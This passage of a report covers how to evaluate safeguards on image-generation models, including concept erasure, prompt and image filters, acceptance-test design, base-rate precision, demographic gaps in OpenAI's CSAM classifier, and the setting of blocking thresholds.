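| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 25.1 | 36.5 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 30.5 | 12.1 |

The three steering methods at the top hardly reduced sexual content, although Safe Latent Diffusion did well on I2P. Prompt wording probably explains part of the difference. Few I2P prompts state the harmful content openly, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt to make their meaning clear. A safeguard can do well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other, so a test should include both kinds.

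Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger protection generally reduces image quality. MACE fits that pattern. It had the lowest failure rate in three of the four categories but damaged image quality the most, and some of its success may come from pictures too poor to show anything recognisable. TRCE is an exception, because it removed the most sexual content and did the least damage, although it was worse than Safe Latent Diffusion on illegal activities. Every method struggled with copyrighted characters. TRCE again had the best result, 15.7%, compared with 82.6% for the unprotected model.

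The same study tested filters around the model. Without a filter, 79.0% of prompts produced a risky image. A keyword list lowered this to 11.9%, a text classifier to 17.0%, and two image classifiers to 51.0% and 66.2%. Using all four together lowered it to 8.9%. Every filter let more through when the prompts were written to evade it.

The researchers infer that risk is easier to detect in prompts than in images. Their test favours that result, because the prompts state the risk clearly and the researchers compiled the keyword list for these same categories. The filter test also includes no benign prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would score a perfect 0%, and we can't tell from the 11.9% how many harmless requests the keyword list would block.

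### Why average scores miss lost concepts

T2I-RiskyPrompt measures damage to benign use with FID and the CLIP score, both calculated over a large and varied set of pictures. TRCE lowered the CLIP score from 30.97 to 30.48. Every picture may have matched its prompt slightly less well, or 3% of the pictures may have lost half their score while the rest didn't change.

FID is even less sensitive to the loss of a single concept. It compares the average features of two sets of pictures, and then their spread. If pictures of one concept make up a share f of the set, and they all move a distance d in feature space, the average moves by f × d. The first part of FID squares that movement:

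$$\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2 = f^2 d^2$$

If one picture in a thousand is affected, the contribution is a millionth of d². The part of FID that compares spread also changes very little when f is small. A model could therefore lose the ability to draw stethoscopes, or any of thousands of other concepts, without visibly changing its FID. Only a test that prompts the model for particular concepts, as the Side Effect Evaluation does for everyday objects, can find such losses.

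### An acceptance test

The following test needs a few thousand prompts, a judging model and several people to check its work.

| Step | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | Write down what the service forbids and allows, with borderline examples, and set the pass marks | Staff who read the policy label the same pictures differently, or someone sets the pass marks after seeing the results |
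| 2. Pairs | For each harmful prompt, write a benign one that differs only in what makes the first harmful | A simple word list can tell the two sets apart |
| 3. Neighbours | Add benign concepts that look like the blocked one or often appear with it | The list contains only common objects, which survive most safeguards |
| 4. Before and after | Run every prompt with and without the safeguard, using the same starting noise | The model couldn't draw the concept in the first place, or the count includes refusals but not altered pictures |
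| 5. Human check | Have people label a sample of the results, including those the judge passed | The judge rates broken pictures as safe, or makes more mistakes for some groups than for others |
| 6. Report | Give every category and group its own result and margin of error | The average passes but one category or group does badly |

Suppose a service for illustrators forbids gratuitous pictures of injuries. A harmful prompt could be paired with a benign request for a first-aid drawing of the same injury. The neighbouring concepts to test would include those that look similar, such as red paint, birthmarks and stage make-up, and those that appear in the same pictures, such as ambulances and surgeons. Checking which concepts occur together in the unprotected model would help find more. If the policy covers nudity, the benign prompts should include life drawing, breastfeeding, a guide to checking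 for breast cancer and diagrams for sex education.

Pairs stop a filter from succeeding by recognising a style of sentence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* describes training data built on the same principle for a text classifier. The developers took sentence templates that tended to make the classifier predict hate, and filled the gap either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a blanket, which made it safe. With 69,000 such examples, an earlier version of the classifier improved from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

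For CSAM, testers can run the benign half of the test as usual, but they need a harmless stand-in for the harmful half, such as the glasses Creţu and colleagues used.

The number of prompts limits how low a violation rate the test can establish. If n prompts produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that a category's rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts with no violations, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000.

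Running the same prompts before and after adding the safeguard makes smaller changes detectable, because the tester can look only at the prompts whose result switched. For example, 30 prompts might stop producing a harmful image and 12 might start. If the safeguard had no effect, the 42 switches should divide about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card compares the new models with their predecessor this way in each policy area. It doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences it marks as significant may be false alarms. With a closed-weight model that offers no control over the starting noise, the tester needs several images per prompt to average out random variation.

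The fifth step produces two numbers for the judge, its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), and these allow a correction. If the judge flags a share m of the images, the best estimate of the harmful share is

$$p = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a judge catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 4% of benign ones, its raw counts can misstate how well a safeguard works. Suppose it flags 20% of images before the safeguard is added and 5% after. Correcting for the judge's errors, the share of images that are harmful fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. The safeguard therefore removed about 94% of the harmful images, rather than the 75% calculated from the raw counts. The judge in T2I-RiskyPrompt was wrong about 8% of the time, so the 8.9% result for the combined filters and MACE's 1.1% result for violence are both hard to interpret.

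A model that judges content against a written policy is easy to adapt, but it may not be the most accurate choice. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes an open-weight model of this kind, notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better.

### What happens when harm is rare

Test sets often contain about as many harmful prompts as benign ones, but real traffic doesn't. Imagine a service with a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones:

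| | 5% of benign requests flagged | 0.5% of benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Benign requests flagged | 49,750 | 4,975 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 48.8% |

That last row is the filter's precision. If π is the share of requests that are harmful,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

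In a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the first filter's precision would be 95%. Only the mix of requests differs between the two cases.

Catching more harmful requests would barely improve the first filter's precision, which would be 9.1% even if it caught them all. Reducing false alarms is far more effective, and it is essential for rarer harms. If only ten requests in a million were harmful, the better filter would still raise almost 5,000 false alarms per million requests, and about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

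### OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier for CSAM and published a model card, which documents how it works and where it fails. Matching uploads against records of known material can't find new images, so platforms also need classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. (ROOST makes free safety software and connected it to the classifier for the launch.)

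The card warns that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, for the reason just described, so OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool, find roughly the same number of abusive ones, and be right about twice as often when it flagged an image. These figures are consistent, since finding the same number among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1.9. But they only compare the two tools, so they leave out abusive images that both miss.

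Among early partners, fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unidentified CSAM, and invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures aren't comparable because the companies counted different outcomes and have different users. Even if they had counted the same outcome, precision would depend on how common abusive images are on each platform. If such images were a tenth as common on another platform as at fal, and the classifier's error rates were the same, the share of flags confirmed would fall from 72% to about 20%.

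The card also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate was therefore two and a half to four times as high for those images (39% against 10–16%). An overall figure could easily hide this gap. If a tenth of the test images had the tag and the classifier caught 88% of the others, it would still catch about 85% overall.

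ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

### Who bears the errors

Each missed image leaves a child unprotected, and on this test set the classifier disproportionately misses images of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues are cautious about the cause, noting that US racial categories don't measure what people look like and that a classifier trained on another country's database would probably have different gaps. They also expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, but nobody can check because those companies publish no cards.

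A developer could lower the threshold until the classifier catches enough images of every group. This would cause more false alarms for everyone. A separate threshold for each group would avoid some of these, but the system would have to guess each child's race. More and better training images seem preferable, though only a few organisations can lawfully hold them.

False alarms also differ between demographic groups. Rodriguez and colleagues cite *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024) as evidence of demographic disparities in image filters. The filters used on DALL·E 2's training data were biased against pictures of women. A filter with the same bias that checked finished pictures would block more harmless pictures of women than of men.

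Some of the loss to artists comes from how developers define harm. T2I-RiskyPrompt counts a surreal portrait of a politician, a samurai's sword fight and a frightening monster as risky. A defence that scored perfectly on it would block ordinary work by satirists and fantasy illustrators. Safe Latent Diffusion adds clothing to nude figures, which would probably spoil many pictures for life drawing and for health and sex education. The commercial systems often refuse OVERT's benign prompts about sexual content, which suggests that they would hinder these uses too.

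These errors also concentrate on certain users. A false positive rate of 1% could mean that every user has one request in a hundred blocked, or that 2% of users, including the nurse who makes leaflets about breast cancer, have half their requests blocked while everyone else has none blocked. The sixth step of the acceptance test should therefore report results by type of use as well as by who appears in the picture.

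### When people disagree

All of these rates depend on human labels, and people often disagree about what is harmful. For T2ISafety, two annotators labelled each image independently. If they disagreed about whether it was safe, or about the type of harm, a third annotator labelled it and the majority decided. Each image ends up with a single label, which doesn't show whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one.

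Suppose everyone agrees on 80% of a set of images and people divide evenly on the rest. Majority voting makes the label of each disputed image a coin toss, so a second team following the same procedure would label about 10% of the whole set differently. Even the best judge would, on average, match no more than 90% of the labels. If one judge scores 93% on such data and another scores 91%, the difference is little evidence of which is better.

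Annotators sometimes disagree because the policy is vague, and testers can reduce this by adding examples and having people label the images again. Other disagreements reflect real differences in judgment. For example, whether someone finds a caricature demeaning may depend on whether they belong to the group it depicts. If only one in three annotators belongs to that group, the others can outvote them whenever the label is decided by majority. It's better to keep the individual votes, report results separately for the images on which everyone agreed, and treat the disputed ones as questions about what the policy should say.

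### Choosing a threshold for each harm

Someone has to decide how high a filter's score must be before the service blocks a request. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, M is the cost of letting a harmful one through and F is the cost of blocking a benign one, blocking is worthwhile when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a harmful image is ten times as bad as blocking a benign one, the service should block when the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A service might reasonably use a ratio of about ten for cartoon violence and a thousand or more for CSAM. A single threshold for all harms would be too strict for cartoon violence or too lenient for CSAM.

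The first filter in the example with a million requests blocks 10.5 benign requests for each harmful one it catches, so it does slightly more harm than good if catching one harmful request is worth blocking ten benign ones. The second blocks about one per catch. A decision to tighten a filter, however, should depend on how many more benign requests it would block for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose that a lower threshold would raise the second filter's true positive rate from 95% to 97% and its false positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. It would catch 100 more harmful requests and block 14,925 more benign ones, or 149 for each extra catch. That may be acceptable for CSAM but is hard to justify for cartoon violence.

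A filter score that means a 9% chance of harm on a balanced test set means a far lower chance on a service where harmful requests are rare, so developers should set the threshold using a sample of the service's real requests. They also need the filter's error rates. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that without published error rates, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly and assign human reviewers to the wrong places.

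The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the service does next. Withholding one picture is a minor inconvenience, but wrongly reporting someone for CSAM could ruin their life. A service can therefore withhold pictures at a low threshold and have trained people review them before it bans or reports anyone. OpenAI gives free access to its classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.
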